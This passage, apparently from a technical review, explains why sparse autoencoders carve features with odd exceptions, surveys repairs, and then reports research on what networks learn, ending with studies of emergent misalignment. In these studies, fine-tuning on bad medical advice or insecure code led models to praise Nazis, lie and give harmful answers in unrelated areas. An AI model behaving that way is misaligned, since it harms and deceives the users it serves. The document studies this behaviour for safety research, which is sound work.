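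Dorrell checked his condition on an autoencoder with 24,576 units, trained on the activations of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. He tested about 3,700 of the more active units on some 65,000 tokens of the kind of web text used in training. None of the 14 million ordered pairs of these units violated the condition. He then lowered the activity threshold and tested 8,800 units, and none of their 77 million pairs violated it either.

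He then applied the same autoencoder, trained on layer 8, to the activations of other layers. It had 22 violations on layer 6, 146 on layer 4, and none on layers 7 and 9. French and German text and computer code also produced violations. For example, one unit that responded to foreign words in English passages was active so often on French Wikipedia that a unit for words like "as" was never active without it.

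These failures show that the condition is not trivially true, but passing it is weak evidence that the theory describes real autoencoders in detail. A single token can be enough to satisfy it. Suppose a unit has an activity of 1 on one token in a hundred and is otherwise off, so its average is 0.01. If it is the only active unit on just one of those tokens, M / m is 100, while the left side of the condition is never more than 2. The test also covered only fairly active units. Even the lower threshold required a unit to be active on 0.2 per cent of tokens, and a unit for one ordinary word such as *short* would be active on far fewer.

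### From broad categories to single data points

If nesting makes broad units unstable, we might expect a large enough autoencoder to divide its categories indefinitely, and Dorrell shows that the idealised version does. Whenever two units with different directions are active on the same data point, a new unit pointing straight at that point could replace both with less total activity. This is the same reduction from 2 to 1.41, and it doesn't require one feature to be nested inside the other.

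With no limit on the number of units, the best solution therefore uses at most one active unit for any data point, and may need as many units as there are data points. Data points share a unit only if they lie in exactly the same direction from the constant c, and those within a distance λ/2 of c need no unit. Because each unit covers only the data points along one line, no unit represents "dog" or "starts with S". Real autoencoders are far from this limit because their training data contain many more tokens than they have units. Chanin and colleagues, for example, trained each of theirs on 500 million tokens. But adding units moves the best solution towards the limit.

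Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, found a small-scale case of this. They ran GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The correct name can come first or second in the opening clause, so two units could represent its position.

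At one point in the network, autoencoders trained on these sentences instead split the position into ten or more units. Each unit was active on a small set of sentences with the same position, and the sets mostly did not overlap. The researchers found no clear meaning in them. Some units may have been accidents of a particular training run, but similar ones appeared more often than expected by chance when the researchers changed the random starting weights or the training sentences.

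Makelov and colleagues also reproduced the effect in a simplified model, where the data came from two round clouds of points. To a human, the ideal autoencoder would have one unit for each cloud. But because points scatter around the centre of their cloud, a suitable autoencoder with many randomly chosen units could achieve a lower loss than the ideal pair. They showed that this was true for any weight on the activity penalty, even with unlimited training data. The bird photographs in the last section showed that a learner can choose a crude rule because it has too little data. More data would not help here, because the objective itself rewards splitting the clouds into fragments.

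Makelov and colleagues caution that such splitting doesn't necessarily mean the autoencoder has failed, since the best sparse description of the network's states may not include a two-way division. This is a fair point about the network as a whole, but it is less persuasive for units that cover an unexplained subset of one value, because a researcher who finds one learns little about what the network represents.

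### Where training can get stuck

Exceptions can lower the loss. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) argues that training can also get stuck at arrangements with exceptions, called partial minima, even if a better arrangement exists. At a partial minimum, changing only the encoder or only the decoder can't lower the loss as long as each unit keeps responding to the same features, although changing both together might.

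The simplest example has two features and two units. One unit is active for both features and rebuilds each of them as an equal mixture of the two, while the other unit is never active. The total error is 1, and giving each feature its own unit would reduce it to 0. Training can still stop at the solution with the shared unit, because the decoder is already the best one for that encoder and the encoder is the best one of its kind for that decoder.

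Tang and colleagues prove that such partial minima exist for every grouping of features that an encoder can produce, provided at least one unit covers two or more features. In their example of four dog breeds, an encoder that can produce a "dog" unit responding to all four can also produce an arrangement in which border collies have their own unit and the "dog" unit responds only to golden retrievers, huskies and German shepherds. This arrangement is also a partial minimum.

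The theory shows that an exception can persist once it has formed, but not why it would form. By the same theorem, the arrangement with a complete "dog" unit is also a partial minimum, so training could equally well get stuck there. Chanin and colleagues' argument is more informative here because it shows that the activity penalty favours the exception.

Tang and colleagues also prove that a low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder has found the right features. When it has more units than there are features, an autoencoder can reconstruct the data perfectly without any of its units matching a true feature. In a test on artificial data with 1,000 known features, autoencoders that limited the number of active units closely recovered about 85 per cent of them. A standard autoencoder with an activity penalty recovered none by the same criterion.

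### Exceptions in the tool and in the network

The gap in unit 6510 probably came from the autoencoder, not from the language model storing the first letter of *short* differently from that of other S-words. The probe found the same S direction in the activations for *short* as in those for other S-words, and the model's answer depended on that direction. In the simulations, the features were complete by construction, so the exceptions can only have come from the autoencoder.

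Makelov and colleagues provide similar evidence for the position of a name. They averaged the activations of sentences in which the name had the same position, which gave one direction for each of the two positions. Replacing one direction with the other changed the model's behaviour much as a real change of position would. Across all the properties they edited this way, the model's prediction matched the one it made with genuinely altered activations more than 80 per cent of the time. The network therefore had a usable two-way distinction at the point where the autoencoders found ten or more fragments.

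So a gap in a unit is not evidence of a gap in the network. Dorrell makes the same point about splitting. A broad category that disappears from a larger autoencoder may still be present in the network, because the objective would have removed it whether or not the network still had it. But these results don't show that networks always have complete categories. Researchers found complete ones with probes and averages because they had labelled the examples and knew what to look for. A network may also learn odd exceptions of its own, and an autoencoder is poor at detecting these because it creates exceptions itself.

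### What the penalty leaves out

The activity penalty differs from description length in two ways, and both favour the exception. First, it ignores the complexity of a unit's boundary. In a two-part code, "starts with S, except *short*" is a longer hypothesis than "starts with S". In the autoencoder, both are settings of the same encoder weights, and a unit with a hundred exceptions adds no more to the penalty than a unit with none. In a real network, where directions overlap, subtracting many exceptions from a unit's encoder weights could disturb its response to other words and increase the reconstruction error. But that increase would come from the overlap and wouldn't measure how long the exceptions take to state.

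The penalty also applies to redundant information. Anyone who knows that a word is *short* knows that it starts with S, so a code based on probabilities would give the S feature a probability of 1 and use 0 bits to state it. The penalty instead counts the S unit's activity on *short* at the same rate as on *sand*, where no other active unit indicates that the word starts with S. With separate units for *short* and S, the penalty counts one fact about spelling twice, and the autoencoder can avoid the second penalty only by merging the units or switching one off.

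The encoder that Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues constructed had a similar loophole, since it stored memorised answers where the measure of compression did not cover them. The autoencoder's measure of compression leaves out the encoder weights, which store a list of the words that the S unit should ignore.

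## Can a better compression objective recover the whole category?

Several changes to the training objective make sparse autoencoders much less likely to leave words such as *short* out of the "starts with S" category. The changes that work add a preference about what categories should look like. Measuring description length properly, in bits, is not enough on its own.

### Counting an autoencoder in bits

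*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) treats a sparse autoencoder as a two-part code for sending a network's activations to a receiver, to within an agreed error. The sender transmits the decoder once and then, for each token, which units are active and how strongly. The description length is the length of the decoder plus the length of all these activities. It excludes the encoder, because the receiver doesn't need it. The worked comparisons also leave out the decoder, on the grounds that its length stays fixed as the data grow.

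If an autoencoder has D units, of which L₀ are active on an average token, describing a token takes at most about

L₀ × (B + log₂ D) bits,

where B is the number of bits needed to state a unit's activity and log₂ D is the number needed to say which unit it is. One autoencoder for GPT-2 small has 25,000 units, with 65 active on an average token. At 7 bits per activity, each token takes about 1,405 bits. Sending the network's 768 activations directly at the same precision would take 5,376.

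At the other extreme, an autoencoder could have a separate unit for every possible text of 128 tokens. Only one unit would be active for each text, so a sparsity penalty would favour this design, but identifying that unit would take about 2,000 bits. (Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits, apparently because they multiplied the two bracketed terms in the formula instead of adding them.) The decoder would also be enormously long, because it would need one direction for each text.

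Ayonrinde and colleagues use description length to choose between autoencoders, not to train them. They fix an acceptable error, train autoencoders of different widths and sparsities that all reach it, and round the activities as coarsely as the error allows. They then select the autoencoder with the shortest description. On images of handwritten digits, the widest and sparsest autoencoders had units that resembled whole digits from the training data, while the narrowest had units for small fragments. An autoencoder in between gave the shortest description, and its units resembled pen strokes that many digits share.

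Counting bits also limits feature splitting. Suppose two features, A and B, each occur on 10 per cent of tokens. An autoencoder can have one unit for each, or three units for "A only", "B only" and "both". The three-unit version always has fewer active units on average. But stating whether a unit with probability p is active takes an average of

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

If A and B are independent, two units take 0.938 bits per token and three take 0.954, so splitting makes the description longer. If A and B occur together on 8 per cent of tokens, three units take only 0.685 bits. As with the clause about penguins, the extra unit shortens the description only if the combination is common enough.

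### Does counting bits remove the exception?

We can apply the same calculation to *short*. Suppose one word in ten starts with S, one in a thousand is *short*, and each unit is either on or off.

| Units | Code | Bits per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" and "short" | Each unit separately | 480.4 |
| "Starts with S, except *short*" and "short" | Each unit separately | 477.2 |
| "Starts with S" and "short" | "Short" only when the S unit is on | 477.1 |

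When the code treats each unit separately, the gerrymandered category gives the shorter description. The complete category gives the shorter one only with a hierarchical code, which Ayonrinde and colleagues propose and illustrate with animals and birds. The sender first states whether something is an animal, then states whether it is a bird only if it is an animal. This always takes fewer bits than separate units for "bird" and "any other animal".

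In the example of *short*, however, the hierarchical code saves only about 0.15 bits per 1,000 words. Another code could match it by first stating whether the word is *short* and using the gerrymandered S unit only if it isn't. This code also takes 477.1 bits, because both distinguish the same three cases: *short*, other S-words and all other words. The exception would make the description longer only if the code included the encoder.

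So a better measure of the activities removes most of the reward for the exception, but it gives no independent reason to prefer the complete category. Ayonrinde and colleagues did not train an autoencoder with the hierarchical code or measure absorption in a language model.

### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka autoencoders build the hierarchy into training. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) arrange the units in a fixed order and train several nested dictionaries at once. The first might contain 2,000 units, and the next might contain those 2,000 plus 4,000 more. Each dictionary has to rebuild the activations using only its own units, and the loss adds up all the dictionaries' errors.

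Suppose the inner dictionary contains the S unit but not the "short" unit. In the last section's notation, the activations for *short* are s + h. If the S unit is active, the inner dictionary leaves out only h, and the squared error is 1. If the unit is off, it leaves out both s and h, and the error is 2. The exception therefore adds 1 to the inner error, but it reduces the activity penalty by λ at the inner level and 0.59λ at the outer level. The complete category has the lower total loss when λ is below about 0.63.

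The method assumes that broad categories belong in the early places. This is plausible for "starts with S", which helps to rebuild many tokens, but a rare broad category might not get into an inner dictionary. If a parent and child first appear in the same dictionary, no smaller dictionary has to rebuild tokens with the parent but not the child, so the method no longer protects the parent. The designer also has to choose the number and sizes of the levels.

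Bussmann and colleagues give an example from a small model trained on children's stories. An autoencoder with 300 units had one for female words, including *she*, *girl* and the names *Lily* and *Sue*. In a version with 1,000 units, the corresponding unit was not active on *Lily* or *Sue*, which had their own units. A Matryoshka autoencoder with 25,000 units also had a unit for each name, but its unit for female names was still active on both.

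They also trained Matryoshka autoencoders with 65,536 units on Gemma-2-2B and compared them with BatchTopK, a standard design that limits the average number of active units across a batch of tokens. With 40 active units per token, the Matryoshka autoencoders had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. They explained 70 per cent of the variance in the activations, compared with 72 per cent for BatchTopK, and took about 50 per cent longer to train.

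### Feature hedging

The inner dictionaries have their own problem because they have too few units for all the features. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show that narrow autoencoders are prone to feature hedging, in which a unit mixes in parts of related features that have no unit of their own.

Suppose an autoencoder has only a parent unit, and the child feature is present in one fifth of the cases where the parent is. If the unit adds an amount c of the child's direction whenever it is active, the average squared error from the child is

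0.8c² + 0.2(1 − c)².

The error is smallest when c is 0.2, so a unit that always includes a little of the child has a lower error than one that represents the parent alone. In a simulation with these frequencies, the trained unit contained about a quarter as much of the child's direction as of the parent's.

Absorption subtracts the child's direction from the parent unit's encoder, while hedging adds some of it to both the parent's encoder and decoder. Unlike absorption, hedging gets worse as an autoencoder gets narrower. Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in language models by adding 64 units to trained autoencoders, continuing training, and checking how much further the old units' decoder directions shifted along the new ones than chance would produce. The shift was much larger in narrow autoencoders but did not reach zero even at 65,536 units.

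Matryoshka autoencoders therefore reduce absorption but increase hedging. Chanin and colleagues tried to balance the two by giving the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss. In a simulation with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 made the two distortions nearly cancel out. On Gemma-2-2B, weighting each level about 0.75 times as much as the next larger one improved several measures while keeping absorption low. But they show that a single weight can't always balance every parent and child.

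### Tying the encoder to the decoder

To stay inactive on *short*, the S unit must have encoder weights of s − h but a decoder direction of s. Tied weights make the two the same, apart from their constants. If the S unit uses s for both, its activity on *short* is s · (s + h) = 1, so it is active on that word too.

The unit could use (s − h)/√2 as both its encoder and decoder direction, which would switch it off on *short*. But on *sand* it would then add half of s and subtract half of h, for a squared error of 0.5. With tied weights, an exception in the unit's boundary also distorts what the unit adds to the output, so the reconstruction error penalizes it.

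In the four-feature simulation from the last section, tying the weights removed absorption and recovered every feature. It also worked with ten features squeezed into nine dimensions, but the reconstruction was no longer perfect. This is because tying assumes that the best direction for detecting a feature is also the best one for rebuilding it. When features overlap, the encoder may need to subtract the influence of neighbouring features, which tied weights prevent. These results come only from toy models. Tying also doesn't prevent hedging, since Chanin and colleagues calculated the loss for a single tied unit and found that it was still lowest for a mixture of parent and child.

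### Grouping units

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) counts a group of units, rather than a single unit, as one active component. The method limits the number of active groups per token but doesn't penalize the separate units inside an active group. A second penalty discourages each group from using more dimensions than it needs.

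If one group contains both s and h, the group counts once for *sand* and once for *short*, so leaving out the S direction for *short* saves nothing. The method assumes that related variations share a space of a few dimensions. This suits the months of the year, whose activations form a ring in some language models, better than it suits "starts with S", because a group of six units can't contain a separate direction for every S-word. Words outside the group could still absorb the S direction.

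On GPT-2 small, with groups of six, 8.7 per cent of cases showed the S-type failure, in which none of the main letter units activates, compared with 21.4 per cent for the best ungrouped autoencoder. A broader measure of absorption, covering ten families of concepts such as weekdays, countries and colours, fell from 46.4 to 23.9 per cent. Reducing the group size to two raised it to 43.4 per cent.

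The grouped autoencoder reconstructed activations slightly less well than BatchTopK. It scored 98.7 per cent against 99.7, where 100 per cent means that the model predicts text as well as it does with its original activations. The groups were also harder to describe. A language model wrote a description of each component and then predicted when it would be active. It scored 83.2 per cent on the groups and 86.3 to 88.4 on ordinary units. One group responded to days, months, years and seasons, so it was broader but harder to label simply.

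### Comparing units across many tokens

The activity penalty adds up activities token by token. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty based on each unit's activities across a whole batch. It pairs each unit with the unit whose decoder direction is most similar. For each of the two, it squares the unit's activities, adds them up over the batch and takes the square root. The penalty is the sum of the two results, weighted by the squared similarity of their directions.

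Suppose a batch contains 100 S-words, one of which is *short*. With complete categories, the S unit has activity 1 on all 100 words and the "short" unit has activity 1 on *short* alone. With absorption, the S unit is active only on the other 99 words, and the merged unit has activity √2 on *short*.

| Arrangement | Sum of activities | Sum of the two square roots |
|---|---|---|
| Complete categories | 101 | √100 + √1 = 11 |
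| *Short* left out | 100.4 | √99 + √2 = 11.4 |

The ordinary penalty favours the exception, but taking square roots makes it favour the complete category. Weighting by similarity strengthens this effect, because s and h are perpendicular and so incur no penalty, while the merged direction overlaps with s.

The sum of square roots isn't always lower for the complete category. If half the S-words were *short* and the word's own direction were five times as strong as the S direction, the exception would have the lower sum. Jin and colleagues derived a condition under which their penalty works against absorption, and found that the condition held in 88.1 per cent of 4,555 absorbing pairs in their trained autoencoders. Their method assumes that units with similar directions represent parts of the same concept, and they acknowledge that it may suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately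 similar.

### Anchoring units to known categories

Feature anchoring uses human knowledge directly. Tang and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the encoder weights and decoder directions of certain units close to directions chosen in advance. Where the true features are unknown, they get these directions by averaging the activations of labelled examples. A researcher could average the activations for many S-words, including *short*, and hold one unit near that direction. The unit would then stay active on *short*, as a tied unit would.

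Anchoring some units also seems to help the others. In the test with 1,000 artificial features, BatchTopK closely recovered 89.4 per cent of the unanchored features, up from 84.8 per cent without anchoring. On image representations from the model CLIP, the researchers anchored 30 units to the averages of labelled classes in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The share of class averages closely matched by a unit rose from zero to about 24 per cent. These figures measure how well the directions match, not how often a unit leaves out members of its category. The method also requires at least some of the right categories to be labelled beforehand.

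### The repairs on one benchmark

Jin and colleagues compared several repairs using SAEBench, a standard collection of tests for sparse autoencoders. They trained every design on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B with five random seeds. Each design had 65,536 units, with an average of 100 active per token. The comparison includes OrtSAE, which penalizes similar decoder directions without using activities across the batch. A prediction score of 1 means that the model makes the same predictions as it does with its original activations.

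| Autoencoder | Absorption rate | Prediction score |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.9621 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.9597 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.9615 |
| C²R | 0.066 | 0.9628 |

Jin and colleagues prefer their own method because Matryoshka autoencoders reconstruct the activations less faithfully. That difference is small here, and someone mainly concerned about missing members could reasonably accept it. But the ranking may not hold elsewhere, since BatchTopK had less complete absorption than the Matryoshka version in Dalili and Mahdavi's tests on GPT-2 small.

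The benchmark's results call for some caution. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of its measures of overall quality and found that two could get worse as an autoencoder trained. Both test whether switching off units affects only the intended concept, and one was among the measures that had improved in the experiment on balancing hedging and absorption. The audit did not cover the absorption measure, which diagnoses one specific fault.

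Artificial data can be built from known features, which makes it possible to check whether a method recovers them. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a test with 16,384 such features, about two thirds of them arranged in trees of parents and children. Matryoshka autoencoders matched the true features best, despite relatively poor reconstruction, but no design recovered them perfectly. Another design, which selects its units one at a time, rebuilt the activations well without learning the true features. The trees favour Matryoshka autoencoders, which assume a hierarchy, so their result is better evidence that they work when that assumption holds than that language models are organised hierarchically.

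### Preferences that brevity does not supply

Each repair favours complete categories because its designers added an assumption about what shape categories take. Matryoshka training puts broad categories before narrow ones, tied weights impose a symmetry between detecting a feature and reconstructing it, and grouping keeps related directions together. C²R treats similar directions as parts of one concept, and anchoring uses some categories supplied by people. These assumptions serve the same purpose in an autoencoder as the philosophers' proposals about naturalness and convexity were meant to serve in a description language.

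Researchers can use the first-letter test to check whether a built-in assumption suits spelling, but they have no such check for a category whose members nobody has listed.

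## When a general rule and an odd one both fit, which does a network learn?

The odd exceptions in a sparse autoencoder can come from the autoencoder itself, but a network can also learn odd rules. Its design makes some rules more likely than others even before training, and the likelier ones tend to be simple by the measures researchers have tried. Once a network has learned from human text, how simple a rule is for it also depends on the features it has already formed. A broad change in behaviour can then be easier to learn than a narrow one, even if people would expect the network to learn the narrow one.

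### Simplicity before training

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied small networks that take seven binary digits as input and output 0 or 1. There are 128 possible inputs, so a string of 128 outputs, listed in a fixed order, fully describes what a network does. They set the weights at random 100 million times and recorded the resulting strings.

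They scored the complexity of each string with a Lempel-Ziv measure, which is related to the methods in file-compression programs. It counts roughly how many new pieces appear as one reads through the string, so repetitive strings score low. A string's probability fell by about half with each extra bit of complexity, as it would under a simplicity prior. But the number of possible strings doubles with each extra bit, so every level of complexity was about equally common among the random networks.

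The researchers then trained networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. A learner that chose at random among all the strings that fit the training half would do no better than guessing. The networks did much better than that on simple targets, but poorly on very complex ones. In one type of network, widening the range of the starting weights weakened the bias toward simple strings. The simplest strings were still about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average string, but there were so many complex strings that the networks made many more errors on simple targets.

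The Lempel-Ziv measure depends on the order of the inputs, although Mingard and colleagues report similar results with other measures. For images, they used an estimate of the density of the boundaries between a network's categories. A low Lempel-Ziv score does not rule out a grue-like switch, because a string of 100 ones followed by 28 zeros is nearly as simple as a string of 128 ones.

The bias also depends on the activation function, the formula that each neuron in a network applies to its total input. Earlier work traced the bias to ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) searched for the activation functions that generalised best on various tasks. For sorting images into classes, they found nothing much better than ReLU. When networks had to predict the class as a number,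 or work with tables of mixed data, they found functions that gave more complex solutions and better accuracy. In tasks with shortcut features, different activation functions led networks to rely on different features of the images. The activation function is therefore part of a network's description language, and changing it can change which rules are easy to learn.

### Correct and false answers at equal frequency

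Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained language models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a false one. In some collections the false solutions contained random errors. In others they followed one consistent false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c. In a two-part code, the learner must store each random error separately, while the false rule takes about as many bits to state as the true one. This suggests that models should favour the truth over random errors but not over a consistent false rule.

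Researchers usually test such models by checking whether they give the correct answer a higher probability than one false answer. Krestnikov found this test misleading when errors can take many forms. Suppose half the answers in the training data are correct and the rest are split evenly among ten errors. A model that simply reproduces these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each false answer 0.05, so it passes every comparison without favouring the truth. Krestnikov therefore measured the correct answer's share of the combined probability of the correct answer and all the possible false ones. A model that reproduces the frequencies scores 50 per cent.

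The correct answer's share was 59.0 per cent against random errors in models with 86 million parameters (weights). The effect looked much larger on the usual test, where the correct answer was ahead in 87.4 per cent of comparisons. The correct answer's share was 48.8 per cent against a consistent false rule, or 49.3 per cent when the two solutions had the same length. Smaller models did not favour the correct answer in either case, but the measure is less reliable for them because they give a lot of probability to answers that never occurred in training.

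When the 86-million-parameter models generated their own solutions, those trained on random errors got 52.8 per cent right, compared with 35.5 per cent for those trained on a consistent false rule. This may be partly because random errors spread probability across many wrong answers, making it easier for the correct answer to be the most probable.

The training loss does not favour the truth here. Because correct and false solutions are equally common, the loss is lowest when a model assigns the correct answer a probability of exactly 50 per cent. A model that always assigns it 59 per cent needs about 0.02 extra bits per answer. Only one of the two hypotheses in Goodman's riddle can be right, whereas both rules keep producing solutions in Krestnikov's data, so the shortest description of the data should normally include both.

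Models' preferences depended strongly on how common each rule was. When 60 per cent of the solutions followed the false rule, models gave the false solution the higher probability in 72 per cent of comparisons. When 80 per cent followed it, that figure rose to 90 per cent. Models trained on Wikipedia paragraphs did not favour the true version over one that consistently replaced some names with others, such as "France" with "Japan".

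### Why Krestnikov withdrew the claim about description length

In the first version of the paper, Krestnikov argued that models favour the truth more strongly when the false system takes longer to describe. Krestnikov withdrew this claim because the two experiments designed to support it failed to on the new measure.

In one experiment, each problem's false solution followed a rule drawn at random from several false ones. A two-part code needs log₂ N bits per problem to specify which of N equally likely rules applies, so adding rules should have helped the correct answer. As the number of rules rose from one to ten, the share of comparisons the correct answer won rose from 47 to 90 per cent, but its share of the total probability fell from 47.9 to 38.7 per cent. It won more comparisons only because the false answers divided their probability among more forms.

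The other experiment used a single false rule with an adjustable length. The false answer to a multiplication was the correct answer plus a number from a fixed table, which had 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries. Longer tables take more bits to state, but the correct answer's share did not rise with length. In the 86-million-parameter models it was 55.6, 51.9, 52.6 and 51.3 per cent. When Krestnikov counted only the false answer that appeared in the data, the share rose with length, from 55.6 to 71.8 per cent. A model that has not learned the table spreads its probability over several entries, so the correct answer can more easily be more probable than any one of them.

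The remaining evidence suggests that predictability matters. In a further experiment with larger models, Krestnikov kept the set of possible false answers the same and varied how the training data selected one of them. The table gives the results for models with 474 million parameters.

| How the data select the false answer | Correct answer's share |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
| By the sum of all the numbers in the problem, which the models did not learn to use | 54.8% |
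| By the last digits of three numbers | 48.8% |
| By the last digits of two numbers | 49.2% |
| By the last digit of one number | 43.4% |

The models partly learned a rule that adds a different amount to the correct answer depending on one digit. The rule looks arbitrary to people, but it makes the false answers predictable. The result also held in models with up to 3.08 billion parameters.

Despite the 43.4 per cent share, the correct answer was still more likely than the false answer that the rule selected, with 65.1 per cent of the probability when only those two are compared. The models may also have given the correct answer less probability for some other reason, which Krestnikov could not check because the weights had been deleted. Compression could still explain the result, because a predictable selection also takes fewer bits to store, but the experiment does not separate the effect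 of compression from that of predictability.

One result of the table experiment fits neither explanation. A table with a single entry gives a short, perfectly consistent false rule, yet the correct answer's share was above 50 per cent at every model size and reached 62.6 per cent in the smallest. This false rule changes only the first multiplication and leaves the rest of the solution correct, but Krestnikov has not established whether that explains the difference.

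### Bad advice about medicine

Krestnikov's models started with random weights, but most language models in use are first pretrained on a very large collection of text, mostly written by people. Developers then fine-tune them, or train them further, on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning on harmful examples from one field can make a model misaligned in many others, so that it acts against the wishes or interests of the people it is supposed to help. This is called emergent misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment* that researchers discovered it when a model they had fine-tuned to write insecure code began to praise Nazis and lie about facts in unrelated conversations.

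*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) used this effect to study how models choose between rules. If every training example is bad medical advice, the examples fit both "give harmful answers" and "give harmful answers to medical questions, and otherwise behave as before". The narrow rule has an extra condition, but most people seem to find it the more natural lesson. Experts surveyed in advance failed to predict the broad effect.

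In early experiments, the team fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60 per cent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 per cent of general questions. Adding good advice on other subjects did not teach it the narrow rule of giving bad advice only on medicine. It still gave misaligned answers to general questions when only a sixth of the examples were bad. Those answers disappeared when there were twelve good examples for each bad one, but by then the model gave bad medical advice less than 5 per cent of the time.

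To force the model to learn the narrow rule, the researchers penalised changes to its answers outside medicine. They measured these changes by KL divergence, the average number of extra bits needed to encode one model's output using another model's probabilities. With a strong enough penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. The network could therefore represent the narrow rule, but it did not learn it under ordinary fine-tuning.

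The researchers compared the efficiency of the two solutions, meaning how low a loss each could reach with a small change to the model. Fine-tuning adds learned numbers to the original network, and the size of this change is its norm, the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. They scaled each solution up and down and measured its loss on the bad medical advice. The narrow solution usually needed a larger norm to reach its lowest loss, and that loss was still higher than the general solution's.

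They also compared stability, meaning how well each solution withstood random changes. They replaced the learned numbers x with

√(1 − ε²) x + εy,

where y is noise perpendicular to x and ε sets the amount of noise. At ε = 0.6, for example, the result contains 0.8 times the original x. At every noise level, the loss increased more for the narrow solution. The narrow solution was also unstable during further training. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued fine-tuning on the medical examples, the model went back to giving misaligned answers on other subjects.

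Both measures are loosely related to description length. If a code gives small changes shorter descriptions than large ones, a solution with a smaller norm takes fewer bits to describe. A solution that tolerates noise also takes fewer bits, because its numbers can be less precise. In such a two-part code, the general rule would have both the shorter hypothesis and the shorter description of the data. But the researchers did not measure either solution in bits, and the result would depend on the code used for the weights.

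It is not obvious why the general rule should fit the data better, since the narrow rule's condition is true of every training example. One possibility is that the network applies the condition imperfectly. Suppose the general rule gives each bad answer a probability of 0.5, a loss of 1 bit. The narrow rule gives 0.6 in 95 per cent of cases, but only 0.001 in the other 5 per cent, where the network fails to recognise the question as medical. The narrow rule's average loss is then higher, at about 1.2 bits, even though it predicts 19 answers out of 20 better. But language models are good at recognising medical questions, so such failures may be too rare to matter. Another possibility is that a rule without a condition is quicker to fine-tune well.

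Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrower solution by varying the learning-rate schedule while fine-tuning a model on risky financial advice. No run greatly reduced broad misalignment while keeping the loss similar or lower. In most of their other tests, too, models with a lower training loss were more misaligned. These results support the view that ordinary training leads to the general solution, although Soligo and colleagues' penalty shows that changing the objective can lead to a different one.

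### How broad is the learned rule?

The learned rule is probably narrower than "give harmful answers". In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested 12 combinations of model and training data on 822 prompts from real users, chosen because a model could answer them harmfully. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's activations for each prompt were from its average activations for the training prompts. The further away a prompt was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The average rank correlation was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance rose. This figure is based on averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and on the best-performing layer of each network, so distance probably predicts the harmfulness of a single answer less well.

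The format of the training examples also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code with the same content, the model trained on it became much less misaligned. Across the datasets they tested, changing the format reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5 per cent.

Models fine-tuned on different kinds of harmful advice often represent misalignment by similar directions in their activations. In one model, Li and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.77 between the directions for medical and financial advice. But in the same model, the directions for medical advice and insecure code were nearly perpendicular, with a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model fine-tuned on harmful medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5 to 15.3 per cent.

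These results are evidence against the idea that fine-tuning simply switches a model to an evil character. When Li and colleagues instead instructed models to act evil, harmfulness was almost uncorrelated with distance on average, although individual models differed widely. The results are compatible with Soligo and colleagues' finding that a medicine-only rule is harder to learn. The boundary seems to depend on which prompts are similar in the network's activations and need not match either "all questions" or "medical questions".

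Not every model learns a broad rule. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared them with versions fine-tuned on secure code. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, were more misaligned than their secure-code versions in both training runs. Where misalignment increased, the increase became statistically significant only after the models had learned an average of 93 per cent of the skill of writing insecure code. This delay is hard to explain if the broad rule is easier to learn at every stage.

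But a model that gives no misaligned answers may still have learned the broad rule. In Soligo and colleagues' early experiments, some models trained with a weak KL penalty seemed well behaved on general questions, but became misaligned when the researchers scaled up the changes from fine-tuning. These models had learned the broad rule too weakly for it to show in their answers. The same could be true of some of Schreiber and Goldstein's early checkpoints.

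Apparent effects can also come from details of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning a model on risky financial advice. About 40 examples of safe advice seemed to reverse the effect, and further training on risky advice did not bring it back. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again. The result covers only one base model, but it shows that an experiment meant to compare safe and harmful advice can also compare long and short answers.

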